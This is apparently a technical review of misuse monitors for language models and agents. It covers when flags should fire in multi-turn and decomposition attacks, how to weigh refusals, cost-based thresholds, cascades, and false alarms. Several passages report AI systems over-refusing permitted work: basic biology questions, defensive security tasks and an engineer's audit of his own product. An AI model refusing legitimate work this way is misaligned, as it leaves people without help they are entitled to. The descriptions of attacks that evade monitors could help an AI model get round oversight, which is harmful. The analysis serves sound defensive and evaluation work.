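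An average time to detection covers only the conversations the system caught. A detector that catches a few obvious attacks immediately and misses the rest will therefore look fast, so evaluations should report recall alongside the average.

Some studies treat an earlier flag as always better. *SpecGuard* (2026), a monitor for multi-turn jailbreaks, reports how far into the dialogue its evidence was complete, and counts detection by the midpoint as an advantage. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a small classifier on 500 five-turn conversations in which the openly harmful request comes last. The classifier flagged all of them, typically by turn 2, though the paper notes that this is partly an artifact of its fixed templates. Even without that problem, a flag at turn 2 comes before the user has made the harmful request.

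Early flags also rest on less evidence. When Ozmen and Majumdar tried to tell successful attacks from failed ones, their AUROC was 0.70 with six turns and about 0.65 with four.

### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues define a period in which the first flag should fall. It depends on what the AI agent does, not on what the user writes:

- E is the agent's first message that commits to anything harmful.
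- O is its first message that commits to the overall harmful goal.
- O_exec is the first action with a tool at or after O, which carries out the goal.

The *harm window* runs from E to O_exec, inclusive. A first flag before E is early, and one after O_exec is late.

In one example, an agent helps a user steal a company's data over 72 messages. It drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data at message 68. The window for the first flag runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag at message 14 is too early, because the draft has not yet harmed anyone, and one at message 71 is too late.

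A flag on the harmful message itself can still prevent the harm if the system holds that message back. Zhang and colleagues build this into their definition of stopping a conversation. The system judges each reply after the model writes it, so if it withholds reply t, the last reply the user saw is t − 1. A service that displays each word as the model writes it can't hold back the part already on the screen.

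### High recall with badly timed flags

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on about 6,200 *traces*, complete records of an agent's exchanges with a user and its tools. In 1,164 of them, the user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen smaller requests and the agent carries them out. In half of these, the researchers mixed in unrelated harmless requests. The other traces are 583 harmless tasks, 2,828 cases of prompt injection and 1,644 conversations in which the agent refuses.

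Each monitor in the table is the language model Gemma 4 26B with a different prompt. It scores suspicion from 1 to 10 and may flag at most 10 percent of the harmless traces. The results cover harmful goals split into smaller requests.

| What the monitor judges | Recall | First flag in window | In window, with four-message grace period | In window, threshold fixed in advance | Too early, threshold fixed in advance |
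|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 48.3% | 33.4% | 43.5% |
| The overall intent, from the full history | 95.6% | 16.6% | 43.8% | 3.8% | 88.8% |
| The agent's current action, with the full history | 94.3% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 21.4% | 74.0% |
| Suspicious quotations picked from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% | 63.3% | 37.8% | 52.0% |

Reading the full history to judge intent raised recall from 78 to 96 percent but halved the share of first flags that fell inside the window. Almost all the misplaced flags came before the window. With thresholds fixed in advance, no monitor flagged more than 3 percent of the harmful traces late.

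Much of the difference between judging intent and judging the current action comes from flags that fall one message early. The intent monitor scores every message and often flags the user's request just before the agent commits to it. That flag doesn't count, because the window starts with the agent's message. When Pramod and colleagues ignored the scores of user and tool messages, the intent monitor's share rose from 17 to 41 percent, close to the action monitor's 43 percent. An operator who wants to prevent harm would usually welcome a flag one message early, which is a mistake only if the agent was about to refuse.

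The researchers examined 21 flags that came more than one message early. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a deceptive message, which the labels deliberately exclude. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the labels were late, and one had no basis. Whether the 18 are errors depends on policy. A monitor with access to the history can detect where the preparation is leading, but the user may still stop, and an operator could let the flag lapse if the user doesn't send the draft.

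To allow for this, Pramod and colleagues also opened the window four messages earlier. This grace period raised each monitor's share of correctly placed first flags by 14 to 27 points and did not change their ranking. The best monitor still placed only 63 percent correctly. A grace period of 16 messages brought every monitor to at least 70 percent, but that is longer than the median window of 10 messages, so it hardly tests timing.

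The timing of the flag also depends on the threshold. Suppose a conversation's scores rise by 0.1 per turn from 0.1 to 0.8, and the assistant first complies in its reply to message 7. A threshold of 0.5 flags the conversation at message 5, two turns early, while a threshold of 0.7 flags it at message 7, just before the assistant complies. Raising the threshold can therefore move first flags into the window. The sequential tests that limit false alarms at every turn do not control when a correct flag occurs.

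The action monitor's 43 percent comes from the threshold that worked best on the test traces. With a threshold fixed in advance on separate harmless traces, its share fell to 21 percent, below the 33 percent for the monitor that sees only the current message. That threshold happened to be loose, and flagged 13 percent of the harmless test traces. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with 500 random sets of harmless traces, the action monitor still averaged only 26 percent, compared with 33 percent for the current-message monitor. The full history clearly helps a monitor recognize harmful traces, but the evidence that it helps with timing is much weaker.

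The labels add further uncertainty, because a language model, Claude Opus 5, chose where each window opens. A second model also labeled 40 traces, and the two models chose the same message in 27 of them. Their labels mostly differed on whether an action was harmful at all, not on when it happened. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful traces, and the researchers left those 105 out of the timing results. A single Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages in these traces. It had access to the user's goal, so it sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked.

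The case for judging the agent's action is much stronger for prompt injection, where harmful and harmless traces differ only in how the agent responds to the malicious instruction. On these traces, the intent monitor had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while the action monitor reached 0.985 and placed 95 percent of its first flags in the window, which is usually two messages long.

### Whether a refused request is evidence

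For 548 of the harmful traces, Pramod and colleagues made a copy that is identical until the agent first commits to something harmful. In the copy, the agent refuses instead. No harm occurs, so they count any flag on the copy as a false positive.

The monitors that judge the agent's action still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies with most of the language models tested, far above the 10 percent allowed for harmless traces. The intent monitor flagged 82 to 99 percent with nine of ten models.

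The action monitors almost never flagged the refusal. They flagged earlier text, which the copy shares with the original. At that point, nothing distinguishes a conversation that will end in a refusal from one that will end in harm, so a monitor can avoid these flags only by waiting for more evidence. The intent monitor, by contrast, usually scored the refusal 8 or 9 out of 10. When an agent declines because the requests look like fraud, its refusal is further evidence that the user has bad intent.

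There is a good argument that the intent monitor is right. The user in these copies pursued a harmful goal, and the refusal doesn't change that. A user who has failed once may try again, and Corll treats such persistence as the main sign of an attack. If the operator wants to find people who attempt misuse, rather than occasions when the assistant helped them, most of these flags are correct.

A refusal is also evidence that takes no extra work to collect, since the assistant has already read the conversation. Suppose it refuses 60 percent of the messages in harmful conversations and 1 percent of those in harmless ones. Each refusal has a likelihood ratio of 60. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the first refusal raises the probability of harm to only 0.6 percent, but three independent refusals would raise it to 96 percent.

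Refusals in the same conversation are rarely independent. When the assistant wrongly refuses a harmless question, the user will often reword it, and the assistant may refuse again for the same reason. Giving each refusal full weight would punish the user for the assistant's mistake. Flagging a refused request also prevents no immediate harm, because the assistant has already withheld its help, and it takes time that reviewers could spend on real attacks.

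A refused request should raise the conversation score but not trigger a flag by itself, except in the few categories where one message is enough. The user's next messages are more informative. The system should treat someone who explains their purpose or drops the subject as less suspicious than someone who pursues the same goal in a new form. When the score rises, the system can check the next replies more carefully, which has little effect on a harmless user. It should not count refused instructions from emails or other tool results against the user, because the user did not write them.

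### Measures that penalize only delay

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, created the split-up requests that Pramod and colleagues used to build their traces. According to Pramod and colleagues, the earlier study's monitor estimates the probability of harmful intent after each request, based on the user's requests so far, and stops the conversation when the estimate passes a threshold. Small models with good prompts did better than reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. The study counts a flag as correct if it comes at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable, so a flag on the first request earns full credit.

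Which monitor looks better can depend on whether flags raised before the window count. With the thresholds fixed in advance, the intent monitor flagged 93 percent of the harmful traces before the end of the window, compared with 77 percent for the monitor that is given only the current message. If only flags inside the window count, the intent monitor's figure is 4 percent and the other monitor's is 33 percent.

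The eRisk shared tasks, in which research teams test their detectors on the same data, also penalize delay alone. They began in 2017 with depression and later covered other risks, including self-harm. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's depression task, in which a system read the Reddit discussions of 909 people in chronological order and could raise an alert about a person at any point, but could not withdraw it later.

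One of the measures is *ERDE*, short for "early risk detection error". It gives each person a cost and averages the costs, so lower is better. A missed case costs 1, and a correct decision not to alert costs 0. A false alarm costs a small fixed amount, which in 2017 was the share of people at risk, about 0.13. A correct alert after k posts costs

1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)),

where o is what *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) calls the deadline. With o = 5, a correct alert costs 0.02 after one post, 0.5 after five and 0.95 after eight. An alert three posts past the deadline is therefore worth hardly more than no alert, and costs several times as much as a false alarm.

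Two entries from 2025 show how this can reverse a ranking. The first two rows are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | HIT-SCIR, run 4 | Lotu-Ixa, run 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed people found, out of 102 | 96 | 80 |
| False alarms among 807 others | About 29 | About 71 |
| Median posts read before a correct alert | 8 | 1 |
| F1 (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| ERDE with o = 5 (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
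| Latency-weighted F1 (higher is better) | 0.82 | 0.63 |

HIT-SCIR found more of the depressed people than Lotu-Ixa and raised fewer than half as many false alarms, but ERDE ranks it lower. By a rough calculation, waiting for seven more posts adds far more to HIT-SCIR's penalty than all of Lotu-Ixa's mistakes add to its own. Suppose that each system's correct alerts all came after its median number of posts, and that the penalty for a false alarm is 0.11, the share of depressed people in this data. HIT-SCIR's penalty is then 91.5 for its 96 correct alerts, 6 for its six missed cases and about 3 for its false alarms, an average of 0.11 per person. Lotu-Ixa's is 1.4 for its 80 correct alerts, 22 for its 22 missed cases and about 8 for its false alarms, an average of 0.03.

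*Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) calculated that, on the 2017 data, a system could find only 18 of 52 depressed people, as early as possible, and get an error of 10.61 percent. A system that classified everyone correctly after reading a fifth of each person's posts would get a higher error, 12.00 percent.

The same paper proposed measuring delay as a percentage of each person's posts. Parapar and colleagues object that the number of posts still to come is never known in a live system. They prefer to multiply F1 by a speed factor that declines slowly with the median delay, which ranks HIT-SCIR first again. But they set that factor for long Reddit histories, and it falls to one half only after about 142 posts. In an eight-message chat, waiting until the last message would lower the score by less than 3 percent. An operator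 who borrows either measure has to adjust it for the length of the conversations and for how quickly harm can follow.

The choice also affects what developers build. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026) trained a system to decide when to alert by directly minimizing ERDE with o = 50. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) describes a system that interviews simulated patients. Some scores in that task fall as the interview gets longer, and the paper suggests stopping earlier to improve the system's rank.

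Penalizing only delay makes sense for depression, because the eRisk labels apply to a person's whole history, so no alert can come too early. An early alert can also lead to an offer of help. But in a misuse case, the user may have done nothing wrong in the first few turns, and the flag may end the conversation. Tuning a misuse monitor on a delay penalty alone will push its flags toward the opening messages, where it has the least evidence, so the scoring also needs a limit on how early a flag can earn credit.

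## What false alarms cost and where to set the threshold

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the system does after it flags a conversation. A mistaken flag wastes a little computing time if it only triggers a second, more careful check, but it can cut someone off from a tool they need for work if it closes their account. An operator therefore has to choose the action before choosing the threshold.

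### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a conversation is harmful, given the evidence so far. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a harmless conversation, and C_FN the cost of not acting on a harmful one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

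If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the system should act when harm is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it should act once the probability of harm reaches 1 percent.

The rule also determines how strong the evidence has to be. With a base rate b, the combined likelihood ratio must exceed

(C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − b) / b.

If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the combined evidence needs a likelihood ratio of at least 101 to justify flagging a conversation. Reaching that takes four independent messages with a likelihood ratio of 4 each.

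The rule works only if p is a real probability. Corll's score isn't one, so an operator would first have to find out how often conversations with a given score are harmful in actual traffic.

C_FN covers only the harm that the action would prevent. A ban prevents little if the user can open a new account in a minute. The table applies the rule to six actions. Its harm figures are invented, and 1 unit is the harm that an unnecessarily careful reply does to a harmless user.

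| Action | Cost if the conversation is harmless | Harm prevented if it is harmful | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer automatic review | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A more careful reply | 1 | 40 | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Refusing one request | 5 | 60 | 7.7% | 17% |
| Ending the chat | 20 | 70 | 22% | 60% |
| Banning the user | 200 | 90 | 69% | 90% |
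| Reporting the user to the authorities | 2,000 | 100 | 95% | 99.4% |

The last column matters when an operator can choose among several actions. At a probability of 30 percent, ending the chat is better than doing nothing, but refusing the request is better still. Ending the chat prevents 10 more units of harm than refusing does, but it causes 15 more units when the user is harmless, so it is better than refusing only above 60 percent.

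Some actions aren't justified at any probability of risk. If someone writes about suicide, ending the chat may prevent no harm and leave the person alone, so it would be wrong even if the flag were certain to be correct. A gentler reply does little damage if the person is fine, so the system can offer one even when the probability of risk is low.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging security requests by five properties. Two estimate the potential harm, two estimate the benefit to defenders, including how often legitimate users make such requests, and the fifth is technical complexity. In the cost rule, the harm counts toward C_FN, the lost benefit to defenders counts toward C_FP, and the frequency of legitimate requests affects p.

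### Precision when harm is rare

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, it is

r × b / [r × b + f × (1 − b)].

Corll reports a precision of 81.5 percent, from 534 correct flags and 121 false alarms, and takes it as evidence that the phrase lists are specific enough for production use. But precision depends on the base rate of attacks, which is 5.5 percent in Corll's test. The table keeps the same recall and false-positive rate and changes only the base rate.

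| Share of conversations that are attacks | Attacks flagged per million conversations | Harmless conversations flagged per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (Corll's test) | 50,122 | 11,357 | 81.5% |
| 1% | 9,082 | 11,900 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 908 | 12,009 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 91 | 12,019 | 0.75% |

If 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack, only one flag in 133 is correct. Human reviewers spending three minutes on each flag would need about 600 hours per million conversations to find 91 attacks. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1.2 percent to about 0.009 percent.

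Corll's system blocks the request when it flags a conversation. At a precision of 0.75 percent, blocking every flagged request is worthwhile only if a missed attack does at least 132 times as much harm as a false block. Some attacks may be that harmful, but at a precision of 81.5 percent, the same policy would look reasonable even if a missed attack did less harm than a false block.

An operator can also calculate an upper limit on precision without labeling any conversations. The system can't correctly flag more conversations than there are harmful ones, so precision is at most the base rate divided by the share of traffic flagged. If 0.01 percent of traffic is harmful and the system flags 0.05 percent, at most a fifth of the flags are correct.

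### False alarms per message, conversation and user

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless messages, each conversation has 20 messages, and a regular user has 100 conversations a year. If the errors are independent, the filter flags about 1 percent of harmless conversations. Over the year, it flags 63 percent of harmless users at least once. A developer who reports a false alarm rate therefore has to say whether it is per message, per conversation or per user over a year.

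The false alarm rate per user matters most when the penalty applies to the account. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's guide to OpenAI's coding tool, a request that looks like suspicious security work goes to a less capable model, and repeated flags can send all of the user's requests there.

Waiting for several flags before acting protects users against random errors. In the example above, a limit of three flags a year would affect about 8 percent of harmless users. But a security engineer whose work causes a false alarm on 1 percent of messages would get about 20 flags a year and almost certainly reach the limit. Repeated flags are weak evidence of bad intent when the user's job explains them all.

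In *Cyber Safety*, a page from when GPT-5.3-Codex was the current coding model, OpenAI said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. In newer documentation that also covers GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI still describes measures that take effect when an organization's suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold. Under such a rule, one employee's legitimate security tests could affect colleagues doing other work.

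### Rates that developers accept

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several versions of its safeguards against weapons-related misuse, three of them in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

| Version | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|
| Prototype that human testers attacked | Refused about 44% |
| Improved version for the prototype's range of weapons | False-positive rate of about 1.74% |
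| Version for chemical weapons only | Added 0.38 percentage points to refusals |

The last figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Later work cites this figure. But the paper's best-known result, that testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours, comes from the prototype that refused 44 percent of traffic. The researchers tested the chemical-weapons version only with automated attacks, and it blocked more than 95 percent of them. The paper therefore doesn't show that a system with a 0.38 percent refusal rate would have withstood the same testers.

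The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05 percent of production queries, and human testers did attack that system. The paper compares this rate with the earlier 0.38 percent, but its main comparison table lists a refusal rate of 0.073 percent for the "last generation" system.

The two figures describe different systems. For the newer paper, Anthropic built its own version of the older design, trained it to detect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and set its thresholds so that it refused 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. The 0.073 percent is that version's refusal rate in its first week on production traffic. The 2025 system covered only chemical weapons but had looser limits, allowing up to 0.5 percentage points of added false positives on multi-turn chats from WildChat and up to 5 percent on single-turn ones.

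The successor cut refusals by about a third compared with the rebuilt system, from 0.073 to 0.05 percent. Compared with 0.38 percent, the cut appears to be almost 90 percent, but much of that difference may come from the threshold settings.

The units may also differ. The 2025 figure comes from a sample of conversations, while the 2026 figure is a share of queries. If each conversation had eight queries and errors were independent, a rate of 0.05 percent per query would be about 0.4 percent per conversation, roughly the same as the 2025 figure. Neither paper reports how many production refusals were mistakes.

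### Google DeepMind's error weights

When Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for cyberattacks, they multiplied the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic by 50, the miss rate by 5, and the false-positive rate on hard negatives, here legitimate security requests, by 2. They chose these weights because they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts but find it acceptable to occasionally flag a hard negative.

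These weights seem to make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, but they apply to rates, not to individual errors. In real traffic, harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so one percentage point of false positives is far more prompts than one percentage point of misses. The expected cost per prompt is

(1 − b) × C_FP × false-positive rate + b × C_FN × miss rate.

Weights of 50 and 5 imply that C_FN / C_FP, the harm of a missed attack relative to that of a false alarm, equals (1 − b) / (10 × b), where b is the fraction of prompts that are attacks. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, this ratio is about 1,000.

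The researchers originally gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after finding that the probes missed too many attacks. For the type of probe they selected, the share of short attacks missed fell from 16.7 to 8.6 percent, while false alarms on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.21 to 0.7 percent. They didn't derive the weights from an estimate of damage.

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the change would catch about 8 more attacks per million prompts and cause about 4,900 more false alarms. Only about one in 600 of the additional flags would be correct, compared with one in 78 of all flags at the new threshold. An operator who looks only at overall precision can miss this difference. The cost rule applies to the additional flags, so it justifies the change only if a miss is at least 600 times as bad as a false alarm.

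The low weight on hard negatives could be justified in two ways. Security questions may be a small part of traffic, so that even a high error rate affects few prompts, or a false alarm may matter less to a security engineer than to other users. If it matters equally to both, a weight of 2 against 50 is right when hard negatives make up about 4 percent of harmless prompts. If they make up 10 percent, a security engineer's false alarm counts about a third as much as anyone else's under these weights.

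Hard negatives had no influence on the thresholds, because the data used to choose the thresholds contained none. The weight of 2 affected only the overall score used to compare methods. At its chosen threshold, the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts and 6.7 percent of short security questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that judged the same prompts directly, wrongly flagged 0.3 and 14.1 percent. With both methods, most of the risk of a false alarm falls on people whose work resembles an attack.

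### Cascades

A *cascade* uses a cheap check on all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The first check can be very sensitive, because its false alarms cost only a second reading. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the steps in Anthropic's system:

1. A probe reads the protected model's activations while the model writes its reply.
2. If the probe's score passes a low threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange.
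3. The system combines the two scores before they become probabilities, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.
4. If the combined score passes a second threshold, the system refuses.

The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second reading, and the system flagged 0.05 percent, so the second reading cleared roughly 109 of every 110 cases it received. A 5.5 percent rate is acceptable for triggering a second reading, though it would be unacceptable as a refusal rate.

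The first check also raises the base rate of harmful queries that the classifier sees. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 is harmful and the probe sends 95 percent of the harmful ones to the classifier. Of a million queries, the classifier then reads 55,000, of which 95, or about 1 in 579, are harmful.

The saving depends mostly on the cost of the first check, because it runs on everything. In an earlier Anthropic cascade, the first stage was a small language model that cost about a third as much to run as the second. It accounted for 77 percent of the total cost because it checked all traffic and passed on only about 10 percent. The probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it uses activations that the protected model has already calculated.

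Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. The system treats inputs that score below the lower threshold as harmless, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify. This cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending more cases to Flash eventually made the results worse, which suggests that the probe is more accurate than Flash when its score is clearly high or low.

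The advantage in accuracy is uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers compared thresholds on the test data. The paper gives the share of inputs that go to Flash as 8 percent in one place and about 3 percent in another. Both shares are too large for a fiftieth of the cost unless those inputs are shorter than average. A large saving is still plausible because the probe handles nearly all inputs.

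A cascade can help with four of the five example conversations. Suppose any message scoring 0.5 or more triggers a careful reading of the conversation so far. ORDINARY never triggers one. LONE ALARM triggers one at turn 3, and a good reader would clear the novelist. LATE ALARM and PERSISTENT also trigger readings, and the reader can then flag them. FRAGMENTED never scores above 0.1, so the reader never sees it.

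A cascade misses any attack that the first check passes as harmless. If the first check catches 90 percent of attacks and the second catches 95 percent of those, the cascade catches 85.5 percent overall. Improving the second check can raise this figure to 90 percent at most.

The trigger therefore has to respond to the kind of evidence the attack leaves. A probe has an advantage over a filter that reads one message at a time, because the activations it reads also reflect earlier turns. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that OpenAI's systems use a topic filter as the first check, for example to detect whether a text concerns biology. Such a filter could forward FRAGMENTED to the second reader if each piece were about biology, however innocent it looked. It would also forward every biology student's conversation, which would give the second reader more to review.

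An operator could also send the careful reader a random sample of the conversations that the trigger didn't flag, but this would find few attacks. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack and the trigger misses a tenth of them, about 1 unflagged conversation in 100,000 is an attack. The careful reader would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

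### Who bears the false alarms

Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 version of Anthropic's system that targeted only chemical weapons had much higher error rates for people who asked about chemistry.

| Harmless material | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Chemistry-related queries from WildChat | 3.4% blocked, in addition to the model's own refusals |
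| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% wrongly flagged |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26% wrongly flagged |

The system was more likely to mistake a harmless question for a dangerous one when the question was more expert. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors. Better classifiers should therefore help, but the successor paper reports that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

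Biologists had a similar experience with Claude Fable 5. IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026) reported that when The Verge tested the model at its launch, it declined to explain cell membranes, hay fever and how asthma drugs work. Anthropic said it had deliberately blocked most questions related to biological research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two independent tests of the model. In one, it handed about 8 percent of a broad set of tasks to a weaker model. In the other, it refused almost 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

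Anthropic later cut biology blocks by about 85 percent, but *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The cut would therefore have made a large difference to a student with questions about cells, but possibly none to a virologist.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the burden of false alarms on security staff. It used 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3 percent of those about analyzing malware, but none of those about reading logs.

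The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they were authorized, for example by mentioning that they were defenders, and 11.6 percent of other requests. The statements themselves caused at least part of this difference, because the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent when the researchers removed them and kept the tasks the same. Students may also have mentioned authorization mainly with riskier requests, which would explain some of the difference.

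These refusals came from the models themselves, not from separate filters, and current models may behave differently. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague or evasive answers as refusals, which raises the figures. Still, any judge that reads the whole conversation could have the same problem. An honest explanation should make a request less suspicious, but attackers give the same explanation, so a judge can learn to treat it as a sign of an attack.

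Some of Corll's false alarms came from fiction writers, who probably face a higher rate than the overall 1.2 percent. Corll selected real conversations only if every turn was labeled non-toxic, which would tend to exclude a crime writer's darkest scenes, the ones most likely to trigger false alarms.

Ending the chat when a distress detector flags someone can harm that person even when the flag is correct. The rates for weapons classifiers don't measure this harm, because those classifiers look for something else. An operator has to measure separately how often the distress detector is wrong and whether people keep talking after it responds.

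Both the chance of a false alarm and the harm it does grow with the length of a chat. Suppose that the filter wrongly flags 0.05 percent of messages and that a flag ends the chat, so the user loses the context built up so far. The expected loss is about 0.1 messages in a chat of 20 messages and 9.4 in a chat of 200, which is about 90 times the loss for ten times the length.

### Milder responses

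Switching to a weaker model, as Fable does after most flags, is milder than refusing. At Fable 5's launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable. In The Verge's test, Opus gave nearly complete answers to almost all the questions that Fable declined, so someone curious about hay fever lost almost nothing because of the false alarm.

The cost rule explains why a developer would accept more false alarms when the system switches to a weaker model instead of refusing. If getting the weaker model's answer is a twentieth as bad for a user as a refusal, and switching prevents the same harm, the system can switch at a twentieth of the odds of harm that would justify refusing. But switching prevents the same harm only if the weaker model can't give equally dangerous help.

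A mild response can still cause a lot of inconvenience in total if it happens often. If one refusal inconveniences a harmless user as much as 20 model switches, then switching models in 5 percent of harmless users' sessions is as bad for them as refusing in 0.25 percent. Switching to Opus is also worse for a researcher who chose Fable because Opus couldn't do the task.

The system should tell the user when it switches to a weaker model, since otherwise the user may trust a worse answer. An Anthropic help page describes Fable's fallback as visible.

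### Exemptions and appeals

Anthropic and OpenAI let security professionals get fuller access by verifying their identity. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI acknowledges that its automated monitors may affect people doing legitimate security work while it adjusts those monitors. Users who lose access to the stronger model can regain it by joining the program.

A program that verifies security professionals changes the base rate. If 1 in 10,000 security requests from the general public is malicious, but only 1 in a million from verified professionals is, the same evidence justifies about a hundredth of the suspicion. Verification also solves the problem Campbell and colleagues found, because an attacker can claim to be authorized but can't as easily prove it.

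Requiring users to prove that their work is legitimate also burdens harmless users. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, he would have had to wait several business days, submit an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

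According to KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), a Claude user finished a security fix with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, after a false alarm. This is one person's account, and it doesn't identify the Claude model. But it illustrates harm that refusal rates don't measure. The false alarm delayed the fix, and the operator lost the customer and the chance to monitor the work.

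An exemption makes future flags less likely, while an appeal is a request to correct a particular flag. KIberblick reports that Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows security research on a user's own systems and that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. Not treating a block as proof of a violation limits the damage from a false alarm, as long as the operator checks blocks before counting them toward a ban.

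An appeal that takes days can restore a banned account, but it is almost useless to someone who needs an answer during a cyberattack. For a single refusal, an immediate second check by a stronger model would help more. Operators shouldn't estimate the false-positive rate from successful appeals, because many users will rephrase the question or switch to another product instead of appealing.

### Why a low average doesn't settle the matter

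A developer might argue that if a system flags only 0.05 percent of queries, false alarms are too rare to matter. The argument has some merit. If every false alarm did the same amount of harm, the total harm would depend only on the number of false alarms, not on who received them.

Ten false alarms for one person can do more harm than one each for ten people. Suppose 1 percent of queries come from people in an affected field, and the system refuses 5 percent of those queries and none from anyone else. The overall refusal rate is 0.05 percent. A person who is refused once a year can ignore it, but someone who loses one request in twenty may have to stop using the product for work.

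Companies' own figures can show this concentration. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes an Anthropic estimate for a safeguard that makes the model less effective instead of refusing. It would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect at least 30 percent of their requests.

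Operators should measure false alarms separately for the fields most likely to trigger them, and count how many users get flagged repeatedly. They can then set a limit on false alarms for the worst-affected group as well as for the average.

A high false-positive rate in one field may still be justified. Suppose 1 in 10,000 graduate-level chemistry questions comes from someone building a weapon, and the system catches 95 percent of those. At the 26 percent false-positive rate for such questions, it would refuse about 2,700 harmless questions for each dangerous one. Many people would accept that trade-off if each correct refusal made a chemical attack less likely. The justification would depend on the severity of the harm and the effect of the refusal, so it would not change if chemists were half of all users.
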